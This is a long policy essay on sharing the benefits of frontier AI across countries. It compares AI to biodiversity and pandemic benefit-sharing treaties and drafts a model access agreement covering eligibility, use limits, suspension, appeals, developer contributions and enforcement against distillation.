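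Every recipient could promise not to spread dangerous capabilities, but that promise is useful only once a country has access to them, so it works better as a condition of access than as something given in return. A promise not to build a rival model is most valuable from a country that is able to build one. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a share of AI's benefits could persuade such countries to leave a risky race. But a scheme that rewarded restraint would give the most to the countries that posed the greatest threat and the least to Malawi, which poses almost none.

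The countries with the most to offer are therefore mostly rich or very large. A pure bargain over frontier models would do little for most of the countries that ABS was meant to help.

### Is there a right to a share?

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from technologies powerful enough to transform society. One of their examples is obstetric forceps, which the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed in the early 1600s. Forceps could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. After another inventor published a similar design in 1723, forceps became standard in Europe and then more widely.

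Gabriel and Kasirzadeh base part of their case on what others have contributed to AI. Developers use centuries of mathematics and science, text and images from around the world, publicly funded education, and the work of miners and other labourers in many countries. One reply is that the workers have already been paid and that people whose public text trained a model lost nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that it is far from clear the payments were fair. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people owe nothing for a public good that simply comes their way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this doesn't excuse AI developers, who deliberately gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it.

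Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that the argument might not cover everyone; a fisher on a remote island, for example, may have contributed nothing to AI. But they say the practical answer is to distribute the benefits widely, because nobody can separate out each person's contribution. Governments reached a similar conclusion about gene sequences when they gave up on tracing each one and asked companies for a flat percentage.

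Contribution is still an awkward basis for helping the poor. If developers paid for training text by volume, much of the money would go to people in rich, English-speaking countries, who wrote so much of what is online. Contribution works better as an argument against the idea that the profits belong only where the company has its headquarters. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) makes this point and lists possible remedies, including royalties, taxes withheld in the country where the value arises, and internationally governed funds.

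Another argument is that people everywhere could suffer from a cyberattack or an engineered disease that AI had helped someone create, though most of them had no say in the AI's development. Dennis and colleagues add that poorer countries may suffer more because they have fewer resources to respond. This is a good reason to give those at risk protection, such as software fixes, disease surveillance or emergency help, but a weaker reason to give them the model itself, since wider access could increase the danger.

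The remaining arguments rest on solidarity, a duty to help people because they need it. Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also point to the accident of birth. A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. They argue that if a company can do a great deal of good while giving up little, it ought to.

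They recognise limits to these arguments. A human right to a technology is easiest to defend when people need it for health, food or education. They doubt that most current uses of AI meet that test. Frontier models are also very expensive to build, so sharing them may not count as a "minor" cost. They reply that this cost should be weighed against the possible gain, which could be enormous. That reply is more convincing for hosted access, where serving one more clinic mainly takes computing power, than for a demand that the company give away its weights.

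People's need for help also doesn't mean that the help should be AI. A clinic may get more from a nurse or a reliable power supply than from a frontier model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that other forms of aid often fail to arrive, and that mobile phones have spread useful services in poor countries without many of the complications of aid. They also accept that dangerous technologies may need restrictions, in which case developers could share the benefits through safer tools or services. Someone could therefore accept their whole argument and still want tight control over the most dangerous models.

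### Resources, access or money

The study by Dennis and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Britain, describes three routes by which countries could receive benefits:

| Route | Examples | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power, datasets, technical training | Countries can develop their own systems | May help people to build dangerous systems |
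| Access | Lower prices in poorer countries, tools for health or farming | Uses models that already exist | Misuse; users also need electricity, devices and skills |
| Money | A share of profits, a global fund, shares in AI companies | Recipients can spend it on what they need most | Companies and taxpayers may refuse to pay |

They then identify five difficulties. One is that benefit sharing may be redundant, because companies want customers everywhere and prices tend to fall. In early 2025, sending a million tokens to a leading model in a month and receiving a million back cost about $18, which was 9% of monthly economic output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices for models of a given ability have fallen since, and anyone with the necessary hardware can run an open-weight model without paying its developer.

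The redundancy argument is much weaker for the newest restricted models. At the price Anthropic set for Mythos Preview, the same use would cost $150, or about 140% of monthly output per person in Ethiopia using the earlier figures. Even a user who could afford this would need Anthropic's approval, so lower prices alone wouldn't solve the problem.

Benefit sharing may also be politically unworkable, since it asks companies and governments to give up something valuable. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. To avoid this resistance, the proposed Windfall Clause would have AI companies commit in advance to donate part of any extraordinarily large future profits. OpenAI began with a similar idea, capping investors' returns and giving the excess to a non-profit, but by late 2024 it was reportedly planning to drop the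 cap to attract investment. Companies have more reason to abandon such commitments as large profits become more likely.

Dennis and colleagues also worry that sharing could increase risk, by helping people misuse AI or by intensifying competition. If a country that is far behind receives technology that brings it close to the leader, it may join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Finally, they worry that the leading states may refuse to share what they consider strategic assets, or may use sharing to coerce others.

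They recommend starting with low-risk projects, such as internet infrastructure and specialised tools for health or farming. These wouldn't give a country a frontier model, but about a third of the world's people lacked reliable internet access when the study appeared, and hosted access would be of little use to them.

The Oxford framework published by Adan and colleagues in December 2025 defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Benefit sharing therefore includes stopping the spread of dangerous capabilities, an approach that suits AI better than that of the biological treaties. The framework also considers what countries need before they can use AI well.

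*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025), a companion article from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes more concrete proposals for Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions it groups as the "Global Majority". It calls for public AI infrastructure with open-weight models, multilingual datasets and computing credits, and for a review of AI's benefits and harms led by people from these regions. It also recommends efficient basic models, which countries could adapt to local needs. This would ease the conflict between openness and safety, because countries could share these models freely while controlling more dangerous ones.

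The article also proposes patent pools, in which owners license their patents together, and licences with different terms for different users. Both have helped make medicines available in poorer countries, but they may achieve less for AI. A drug factory with a patent licence can often make the medicine, but a university with a licence to use an AI technique still lacks the weights and computing power.

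### A common buyer

*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper by Lewis Ho and ten co-authors, offers a way for countries with little individual influence to act together. The paper, whose authors included people who worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, proposes a distribution body called the "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would be a partnership of governments and companies.

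The Collaborative is modelled partly on Gavi, which negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for low-income countries. It could similarly pool money from its members and development programmes, then contract with AI companies. If 50 countries each had $4 million to spend, a company would face one customer with $200 million instead of 50 small ones. The Collaborative could also ask for better performance in neglected languages, which a small customer might not be able to secure alone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* also envisages help with education and infrastructure, because people in poor countries face much deeper obstacles than a lack of access.

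Another template is the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank, a reserve of uranium for nuclear power stations. Conditions of membership could include limits on military uses of AI. Ho and colleagues admit that the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to misuse the technology. It would also have to protect its models from theft, which becomes harder as more members use them.

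A common buyer would reduce the imbalance in bargaining power, but most of its money would probably come from richer governments, as it does for Gavi. The Collaborative would then depend less on what poor countries could trade and more on rich countries' willingness to give.

### Can equity be bought?

In *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*, Abbie-Rose Hampton and three co-authors reject the exchange on which ABS is based. They argue that fairness in health means giving people what they need, whereas ABS gives them something in return for what they supply. They conclude that "equity cannot be bought". Two of the co-authors are Eccleston-Turner and Rourke, so the article develops their earlier criticism of virus contracts and is not an independent judgement.

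They also argue on practical grounds that a trade turns governments and vaccine makers into opponents, although both want to end a pandemic. If the WHO distributes vaccine to reward countries for sharing viruses, it favours those with the best laboratories, which tend to be the richer countries. If it distributes vaccine by need, as the PIP Framework requires, a country gets no extra vaccine for sharing.

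Hampton and colleagues propose a permanent version of COVAX, the Covid-19 vaccine scheme, that would supply poorer countries with vaccines whether or not they had shared viruses. It would sign purchase agreements in advance, and a levy on drug companies could help fund it. They want governments to set it up first, so that poorer countries no longer need to hold back viruses as their "one and only bargaining chip".

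Defenders of ABS can point out that free sharing was unfair too, as Hampton and colleagues acknowledge. The WHO's 2016 review praised the PIP Framework as a "foundational model of reciprocity" that could apply to other pathogens. Covid-19 also showed how weak solidarity can be without binding commitments. COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half. By March 2021, rich countries with about 16% of the world's people had ordered about 70% of the year's supply.

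The defenders are right that goodwill is not enough, but the purchase agreements that Hampton and colleagues propose would also be contracts. The main difference is that a common fund would pay the manufacturer, so a country's supply of vaccine wouldn't depend on what its government had to trade. It would be hard to persuade rich countries to finance such a fund before an emergency and keep their promises during one.

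The moral objection is stronger for AI than for viruses. Even a very poor country may be the first to find a dangerous virus, which gives it something valuable for a time. In exchange for access to AI models, a Gulf state could offer cheap energy and India a huge market, while a poor country with neither would have the greatest need and almost no leverage.

Some of the practical objections are weaker for AI models. A government that withholds a virus can delay a vaccine that everyone needs, but a developer doesn't need Malawi's agreement to finish its model. Unlike a dose of vaccine, a hosted model can serve more than one country, as long as there is enough computing power. Safety conditions also differ from demands for something in return. Requiring a hospital to protect its passwords makes its access safer, but requiring its government to grant a mining concession first makes patients'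 care depend on an unrelated trade, which is what Hampton and colleagues oppose.

### Access as a means of coercion

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways a powerful state could use access to exert pressure. It could restrict technology that would otherwise have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restrictions in return for concessions. Or it could share generously at first and make demands later. Suppose a health service uses a hosted model to sort urgent cases and lets its old system lapse. After a few years, the state could threaten to cut off the model, which would put patients at risk. The US order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users showed how quickly access can end, although its purpose was security and, as far as is known, not to extract concessions.

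Safety rules made in good faith can have a similar effect. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries gave up nuclear weapons while five kept them. Dennis and colleagues say the treaty improved security but also created a lasting inequality that countries increasingly resent. An AI agreement could likewise leave a few states with the strongest models and the power to decide who else may use them.

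*Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper from T7, a network of think tanks that advises the G7, recommends binding rights of access, clauses that keep services running, and shared infrastructure. Chatham House advises countries that align with one superpower to put the arrangement in writing, including the conditions under which either side may suspend it. It also advises them to keep enough technical staff to evaluate foreign systems and to leave the arrangement if the terms get worse. Brookings similarly emphasises portability, the ability to move to another supplier.

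These measures would help, but a company's promise can't stop its own government from ordering it to suspend a service. Handing over the weights would protect a country from a cut-off but give up control over misuse. For essential services, a reasonable compromise is to use the better hosted model and keep an open-weight model ready as a substitute. The substitute might work less well, but staff could keep working.

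### The United States and the ABS treaties

The United States has joined only one of the main ABS treaties, the plant treaty. Its position on each instrument is as follows:

| Instrument | US position |
|---|---|
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Signed in 1993, never ratified |
| Plant treaty (2001) | Member since 2017 |
| Nagoya Protocol (2010) | Never joined |
| PIP Framework (2011) | Took part as a WHO member; left the WHO in January 2026 |
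| High seas biodiversity agreement (2023) | Signed in 2023, not ratified |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement (2025) | Left the negotiations in January 2025 |

The PIP Framework is a WHO resolution, so the United States had no separate treaty to leave. American companies can still sign contracts with the WHO. An AI agreement could also use contracts to bind an American developer without US ratification, if the developer agreed and the US government didn't forbid it.

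The United States has joined the plant treaty, which shows that it will sometimes accept a shared pool and a fixed contract. But American plant breeders need seeds from other countries, and the treaty requires little of the companies that use them. The United States would mostly be a supplier of frontier models, so it would have less to gain from joining a similar treaty for them.

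## What would a standard access agreement for a frontier model say?

A standard agreement would set out who may use the model and for what, how they must protect it, what each side contributes, and how a user can lose access or contest a refusal. No developer or government is known to use one. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) found no standard licence even for biological AI tools, a narrower field. The ten clauses below are original to this reference and adapt terms from the biological contracts, existing AI programmes and several data licences.

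Suppose a public hospital in Zambia wants to use a frontier model to find flaws in its patient-record software, a use that developers restrict. The hospital would accept a short fixed contract. The developer would sign a longer one with a public body, promising to serve approved users on those terms. The PIP Framework similarly has one contract for laboratories and another for vaccine makers.

### Three forms of delivery

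With hosted access, the developer can enforce most of the contract itself by blocking requests or closing the account. But the hospital's code has to leave the country, and the developer or its government can end the service.

A second option is to run the weights in a secure facility in Zambia. The developer sends them encrypted, and the facility's chips decrypt them only while the model runs, so local staff can operate the model without copying it. Carter and Butchello mention a similar protected system for high-risk tools that prevents downloads.

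Sensitive data can then stay in Zambia, but control of the service depends on who holds the decryption keys. If the developer renews them daily, it can shut the facility down almost as fast as it could close a hosted account, but if Zambia holds them permanently, the developer can't stop misuse. The model agreement would use keys that last 90 days, which gives the hospital some time to switch systems after a cut-off. An abuser could also keep misusing the model for up to 90 days, so this form of access suits ordinary public services better than the most dangerous abilities. A government with physical control of the building might manage to extract the weights.

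The developer could instead hand over the weights, but it would then have to rely on the hospital to keep its promises. Because one leak would make the model permanently public, the agreement should allow this only for models that the developer could accept releasing publicly. For those models, the contract mainly provides a record of who has them and a claim to any payment.

| Clause | Hosted access | Secure facility | Weights handed over |
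|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Parties and eligibility | Developer and user | Also the facility's operator | Developer and recipient institution |
| 2. Permitted use | Filters enforce part of it | Filters enforce part of it | Recipient's promise |
| 3. Custody of weights | Not needed | Encrypted, with 90-day keys | Listed machines only |
| 4. Onward transfer | No shared accounts | No copies leave the building | No transfer without consent |
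| 5. Modified models | Developer hosts them | They stay in the facility | Same terms as the original |
| 6. Security | Protects accounts | Protects the building, chips and staff access | Protects every copy |
| 7. Reporting | Developer's logs | Operator's logs | Recipient's own reports |
| 8. Benefits | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| 9. Suspension | Developer closes the account | Keys expire | Recipient must delete its copies |
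| 10. Appeal and disputes | Needed | Needed | Needed |

### Eligibility (clause 1)

The plant treaty's contract doesn't vet recipients, so a better precedent for this clause is Carter and Butchello's framework for AI tools trained on biological data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published it in January 2026.

Carter and Butchello first sort the tools into four levels by how much they could help someone cause harm. A model that predicts whether two proteins will interact is at level 1. A model at level 4 might have been trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory experiments to confirm how different variants behave. A tool may also belong at a higher level if it can produce designs unlike anything known in nature or works across many organisms.

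The level and the form of access together determine who may use the tool:

| Risk level | Full model, including weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4. High | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

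To count as legitimate, a user needs a working email address or phone number and a credible affiliation, such as a university post. To check a reason for access, the host also confirms the user's identity, perhaps by video call, and looks for links to the scientific community. For a specific project, the host examines documents such as a grant and may call one of the user's colleagues.

Hosted access requires a lighter check because the host can watch for unusual requests. Google DeepMind already lets anyone use a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, but allows only academic and other non-commercial users to download the weights.

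The framework draws on interviews and a workshop, and nobody has tested how well its checks would stop a determined impostor. For risky requests, companies that make DNA to order often ask for signed approval from the customer's biosafety officer, which the framework doesn't require even at level 4.

This scheme would need two changes for frontier models. The same model may be harmless for translation but dangerous for designing viruses, so the agreement should assign levels to abilities rather than to whole models, much as Anthropic's cyber programme adjusts its filters for different users. It should also prohibit transferring the weights of any model with level 3 or 4 abilities, since checking the first recipient doesn't prevent later theft.

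*Know Your Scientist* (2026) proposes that the hosts of biological models rely on research institutions, which already vet their staff through hiring, training and ethics review. This would save the host work. Most designs from these models also need laboratory tests before they have any practical effect, and laboratory access usually requires an institution. The laboratory argument doesn't apply to cyber tools, because computer code needs no laboratory.

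Institutional checks can also exclude honest applicants. Carter and Butchello's interviewees warned that measures of legitimacy favour established, well-funded institutions over newer ones, particularly in the Global South. The Zambian hospital might have published no research and use a free email account. The model agreement would therefore let a health ministry vouch for the hospital, and would require a person to review every refusal.

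### Permitted use (clause 2)

The plant treaty limits the use of its seeds to research, breeding and training for food and agriculture. The hospital's contract could similarly limit the hospital to using the model to look for flaws in software it owns or has permission to test. If the developer hosts the model, it can set the filters to match this limit, though it may struggle to tell the hospital's code from someone else's.

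Open-weight licences already contain rules on use, though a model's owner may never learn of a breach. The Responsible AI Licenses, first proposed in 2018, let people share AI models and data while forbidding listed harmful uses. Meta's April 2025 licence for Llama 4 has a similar list, which includes work on weapons and malicious code.

Some open-weight licences also set extra conditions for large companies. Under the Llama 4 licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out needs separate permission, which Meta can refuse. Moonshot AI's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 requires commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. An access agreement could copy these simple thresholds. But Meta's rule mainly gives Meta control over rivals, Moonshot's brings Moonshot publicity, and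 neither requires a company to pay into a common fund.

### Custody, transfer and modified models (clauses 3–5)

ABS contracts offer little help with custody, since under the plant treaty, recipients who store seeds are supposed to make them available to others. The custody clause therefore follows Carter and Butchello's protected system, and the transfer clause follows their advice on licences. Carter and Butchello would let users share a level 2 tool with other legitimate users but would forbid sharing at levels 3 and 4. For the higher levels, they suggest a signature instead of a click on a website, so that recipients are less likely to overlook the terms.

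The agreement also has to define what counts as a modified model. The hospital might fine-tune the original on its own code, or distill it by training a smaller model on its answers. The plant treaty covers products that incorporate the original seed, and FAO's contract text gives a plant's pedigree as an example of evidence that a product does so. Training records could provide similar evidence for AI. The definition should include distilled models, or a recipient could escape the contract by training a copy.

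The original model's restrictions would also apply to modified versions, and the recipient would have to leave the model's safeguards in place. The hospital would own its training examples and could take them to another supplier. If it sold the modified model with the developer's consent, the buyer would take over the hospital's duties. The plant treaty has a comparable rule for recipients who transfer intellectual property in a product.

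Hosted fine-tuning lets the hospital adapt the model while the developer keeps the weights. Kembery and colleagues recommend more work on such services because the developer can still withdraw access.

### Security and reporting (clauses 6–7)

Clause 6 has a precedent in the security requirements Anthropic set for its Glasswing partners. The hospital would have to use strong authentication and close the accounts of staff who leave. A secure facility would also need guards and independent inspections. An institution that received restricted weights would have to protect them about as well as the developer does, which few hospitals could afford.

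Reporting would start with the developer's logs. Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that even simple monitoring of the number and pattern of a user's requests could reveal unusual activity. The hospital would report a stolen password or suspected misuse within 72 hours. It wouldn't have to report every flaw the model found, because a list of those flaws would be valuable to attackers.

An AI register, modelled on WHO's public record of virus transfers, could list approved institutions and the abilities they may use. It might have to leave out some names, though, since attackers who saw an entry for the hospital would learn that it was looking for flaws. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees also feared that scientists who identified themselves could face funding cuts or intimidation over their research. The contract should therefore limit who can see the logs and allow their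 use only for security, billing and checking compliance.

### Benefits from users (clause 8)

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License (NOODL), an African data licence released in 2024, shows how a standard contract can require more of richer users. Okorie and Omino (2025), who designed it, argue that giving everyone the same terms produces unequal results. A large technology company and a small Kenyan start-up may get the same free recordings of an African language, but the large company has the computers and money to turn them into a product first.

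Under NOODL, people in developing countries can use the data for free but must share any adapted version under the same licence. Users in richer countries must also provide a benefit before they start. The data's provider chooses the benefit, which could be money, computing power or a joint project. *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*, a summary by the Kenyan law centre CIPIT, adds that users who break the terms lose their rights but can recover them by correcting the breach within 30 days.

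According to CIPIT's *NOODL*, the first community to use the licence was at Maseno University in Kenya, for data in the Dholuo language. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl*, still found no other dataset under it. He criticised the licence for leaving benefits too vague and for charging American companies but not Chinese ones. NOODL counts every country below the World Bank's high-income group as developing, which included China.

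The licence is unclear even about what local firms may sell. Okorie and Omino write that users in developing countries may make commercial use of the data only outside those countries. Tarkowski finds no general limit on commercial use in the legal text. If Okorie and Omino are right, a Nairobi company couldn't sell a Dholuo voice assistant built with the data in Kenya, which seems to defeat the licence's purpose. This ambiguity does more damage in a standard contract than it would in a negotiated one, because people rely on standard contracts without asking a lawyer.

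The Esethu licence is simpler than NOODL, which inspired it. Research use is free, and commercial users pay a fee that must fund new language data. African organisations are exempt from the fee. Rajab, Aremu and colleagues (2025) first applied the licence to recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language, in *The Esethu Framework*.

Rajab and colleagues project that these fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours of speech to 893 within a year, but under their assumptions the fees would buy less than two more hours at the original cost per hour. Monthly fees start at 1% of the dataset's original cost and rise by 20% each quarter, which produces about 16% of that cost over the year.

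Charging for AI access by the user's own size would avoid NOODL's problem with China. The Zambian hospital would pay nothing up to a monthly limit, and a large company would pay the normal price wherever it was based. A company that built a successful product on the model would also pay a small share of its sales into a common fund, as under the plant treaty.

### What the developer might contribute

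Users' payments are unlikely to cover the cost of free access, so the developer would also contribute under clause 8. This reverses ordinary ABS because the provider is the richer party here, though the developer would need some reason to agree.

Take a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue and $5 billion in profit. Assume that it spends $15 billion a year on computing to run its models for users. It also earns $1 billion from covered uses, meaning restricted products it built with health records or language recordings supplied under the scheme. Existing ABS rules would lead to very different contributions:

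| Precedent | Calculation | Annual contribution |
|---|---|---:|
| Cali Fund, revenue option | 0.1% of $50 billion | $50 million |
| Cali Fund, profit option | 1% of $5 billion | $50 million |
| Plant treaty | 0.77% of $1 billion | $7.7 million |
| PIP-style reservation | 10% of computing that costs $15 billion | Capacity that costs $1.5 billion to run |

At Anthropic's April 2026 price for Mythos Preview, a clinic that sent a million tokens and received a million tokens each month would pay $1,800 a year. The $50 million would cover about 27,800 such clinics for a year, and the $7.7 million would cover about 4,300.

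The revenue charge is the easiest to calculate, but a developer that makes a loss still has to pay it, and one that serves thousands of poor clinics pays the same rate as one that serves none. The profit charge is easier on young companies, but a developer could reduce what it owes by spending its surplus on training a bigger model, so the rule would slightly encourage developers to race to build larger systems.

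The plant treaty's rate links payment to the shared resource, which seems fair to the people who supplied the data. But it also gives the developer a reason to avoid that data or to attribute less income to it. If the developer sold a medical tool as part of a general subscription, someone would have to decide how much of the subscription price to attribute to the tool. The treaty also exempts open products from payment, which would encourage unsafe open releases.

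Reserved capacity gives recipients the service itself, and they would benefit as the models improved. Like a vaccine maker under WHO's *SMTA 2*, the developer could either donate the capacity or reserve it at affordable prices. Donating it would cost the developer the equivalent of 30% of its profit. If recipients paid the running costs, the developer would lose only what it could have earned by selling the capacity to others.

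A developer could meet the 10% commitment by offering old chips, off-peak hours at night or a weaker model, so the clause would have to require the same models and response times that paying customers get. Recipients without reliable internet access might leave capacity unused. If they used only half of their share, capacity that costs $750 million to run would sit idle unless the developer could sell it.

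An emergency-only reservation, like the one in the PIP Framework, would cost this developer $125 million a month while it applied. The model agreement would combine the 0.1% revenue charge with a permanent reservation of 1% of capacity, rising to 10% in a declared emergency. The permanent part would use capacity that costs $150 million a year to run, and would let recipients practise with the system before they needed it urgently.

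### Suspension, appeal and disputes (clauses 9–10)

*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) proposes that companies commit in advance to the conditions under which they will grant or withdraw access. The suspension clause is based on this idea. As under NOODL, the hospital would have 30 days to correct a minor breach, such as a late report. If the developer had evidence of an attack in progress, it could suspend the account at once but would have to give reasons within three days.

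The hospital could then appeal to a panel with no members from the developer. The panel would have 14 days to decide, and could restore safer functions in the meantime. Independence matters because the organisation that closes an account is a poor judge of whether it should have done so, as GISAID's disputed suspensions show. Rejected applicants could appeal to the same panel.

Other disputes would follow the plant treaty's sequence of negotiation, optional mediation and binding arbitration. A public body would take FAO's role as third-party beneficiary, so a small hospital wouldn't have to pursue a foreign company alone. The agreement would set the same liability and force majeure rules for everyone, which would avoid the confidential variations in the influenza contracts.

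An order from the developer's government would override the contract. The developer would still have to tell users promptly (as far as the law allowed), refund unused fees and let them retrieve their data. Kembery and colleagues also want governments to consider how to help people who lose access. For the hospital, that could mean paying for an open-weight substitute before any cut-off.

### Who should run admissions?

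A developer knows its model best and can see how people use it. But as Kembery and Reed point out, it can make money by admitting more customers, even if some of them are dangerous. The developer may also refuse a competitor and call the refusal a safety measure. Kembery and Reed criticised companies' access decisions as ad hoc and opaque, and noted that OpenAI's safety framework at the time mentioned trusted parties without saying who qualified. Published criteria would help applicants, but the company would still be judging its own compliance.

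A government can check applicants against intelligence that no company has, and can use it to recognise a front company for a hostile state. But alliances, rivalries and trade disputes could also influence its decision on an applicant such as a hospital, even though they have nothing to do with whether the hospital is trustworthy. Carter and Butchello found that American national laboratories had the computers, lawyers and procedures to run an access system, but that some foreign users might have difficulty taking part in one run by the US government.

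An international body would be easier for outsiders to accept and could apply one set of criteria to every participating developer. Kembery and colleagues warn that countries with separate rules will undermine each other's decisions. An applicant that one country refused could try another. But governments may not share intelligence with an international body, and agreeing on its rules could take years, as the WHO's unfinished talks on pathogens suggest.

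CEPI, an international funder of vaccine research, has set a smaller precedent by committing to an access platform for its own biological AI tools. A funder already knows many of its researchers and their projects, so it can check them with little extra work, but a hospital outside its network wouldn't benefit from this.

Any of these bodies would need staff. If checking one applicant cost $200, 100,000 applications would cost $20 million, or two-fifths of the revenue charge in the example.

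An international body would probably also have to widen access, which could conflict with its duty to refuse dangerous applicants. If governments measured its success by the number of clinics it served, staff would feel pressure to approve doubtful cases. After one serious attack, the pressure would reverse, because the press reports harmful approvals but rarely covers hospitals that were wrongly refused. The United States broke up its Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly because the same agency promoted and regulated nuclear power.

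The standard agreement would therefore divide the work between an international access office and a separate security panel. The office would help institutions with their applications, check that they were genuine and pay for their use of the model. The panel would include members from several governments and the developer. An application would succeed unless the panel objected within 30 days on published grounds. The panel would have no role in funding, and would publish its refusal rates by country income so that others could spot a bias against applicants from poorer countries.

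The developer and its home government would probably insist on a final veto over access to the most dangerous abilities, and they could enforce it because they control the weights. They should have to give the appeal panel their reasons, in confidence if necessary. The panel couldn't force them to provide the service, but it could publish a finding that a refusal had no good security reason.

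## Could such an agreement be enforced?

A developer can enforce much of a hosted-access agreement by closing accounts, but it has little control over weights it has shared or people who never signed. Distillation is the hardest case, because a customer can copy some of a model's abilities without holding the weights. Researchers can now often detect such copying, though not reliably enough to settle a dispute without other evidence. Users who dislike the terms can also turn to open-weight models, which offer a free alternative within months.

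### ABS failures and their AI equivalents

The usual failures of ABS contracts would look different for a hosted model and for weights that a developer had transferred:

| Failure | Example from ABS | Hosted model | Transferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user never signs | A company downloads a gene sequence from a public database | The developer refuses service | Anyone with a leaked copy can run it |
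| The user goes elsewhere | A vaccine maker gets the virus from another country | The user switches to a rival or an open-weight model | The same |
| Nobody can show where a product came from | A breeder develops a new variety from one bought on the market | A company distils the model | A company alters its copy and renames it |
| The provider finds out too late | A drug reaches the market before the provider country hears of it | The developer can stop further use, but not undo past use | The developer can stop nothing |

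Hosted access to an AI model is easier to police than the use of seed sent abroad. If the Zambian hospital in the model agreement began to probe a bank's software, the developer's logs would contain the requests, and the developer could suspend the account the same day. A country that provides seed has no such record of what a foreign laboratory does with it.

Model weights are harder to control after transfer than a virus sample. Someone who steals a virus needs a freezer, trained staff and a laboratory to keep it alive and multiply it. Someone who steals weights can make a thousand perfect copies at almost no cost, and any one of them is enough to run the model. A contract can set a penalty for the leak, but paying it doesn't recover the weights.

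Marking the weights might at least help identify the source of a leak. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in a model's text, which remains if someone steals the weights. When the researchers distilled new models from marked ones, their test recognised 79–81% of the new models' texts. It wrongly flagged about 1.4% of texts from models distilled without the watermark. If each recipient's copy carried a different mark, the developer might learn whose copy had leaked. That could make recipients more careful, but it wouldn't contain the leak.

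### Copying through the answers

In distillation, developers send a stronger model many questions, keep the useful answers and train a new model to produce similar ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples and used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

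A distilled model doesn't gain all the abilities of the model it learns from, and its developers still need computing power. But they can get selected skills in a smaller, cheaper model. Distillation is common around the world and isn't illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competitors.

ABS negotiators have long argued over a similar problem, which they call derivatives. A company may find a useful compound in a plant and then synthesize it without using the plant again. Provider countries tend to say that the company still owes them a share, while companies prefer rules that cover only the plant itself. A distilled model is a derivative in this sense. It contains none of the teacher's weights, but its developers couldn't have made it so cheaply without the teacher.

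The model agreement favors the provider by counting distilled models as modified versions. AI companies that want this broad definition to cover models trained on their own models' answers will find it awkward to defend a narrow one when authors ask for a share of what their text helped create.

### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. According to the agencies, DeepSeek had run organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models since late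 2024, and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which falls short of saying that the government directed them. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

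Chinese officials had already defended distillation in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US Commerce Department officials warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns* reports that the US agencies also recognise distillation as a legitimate and useful research technique, but object to companies using it on a huge scale to extract abilities that the model's owner has restricted.

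Accounts differ on how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. The US official said that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security. Stricter account checks could widen the gap again if Washington is right, but they would only slow Chinese developers down if distillation is one factor among several.

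The case also shows that a provider may respond late even when it has logs. OpenAI and Anthropic made public accusations in early 2026, more than a year after the first campaigns the agencies describe. By then, several of the accused companies had published open-weight models that nobody could withdraw from circulation.

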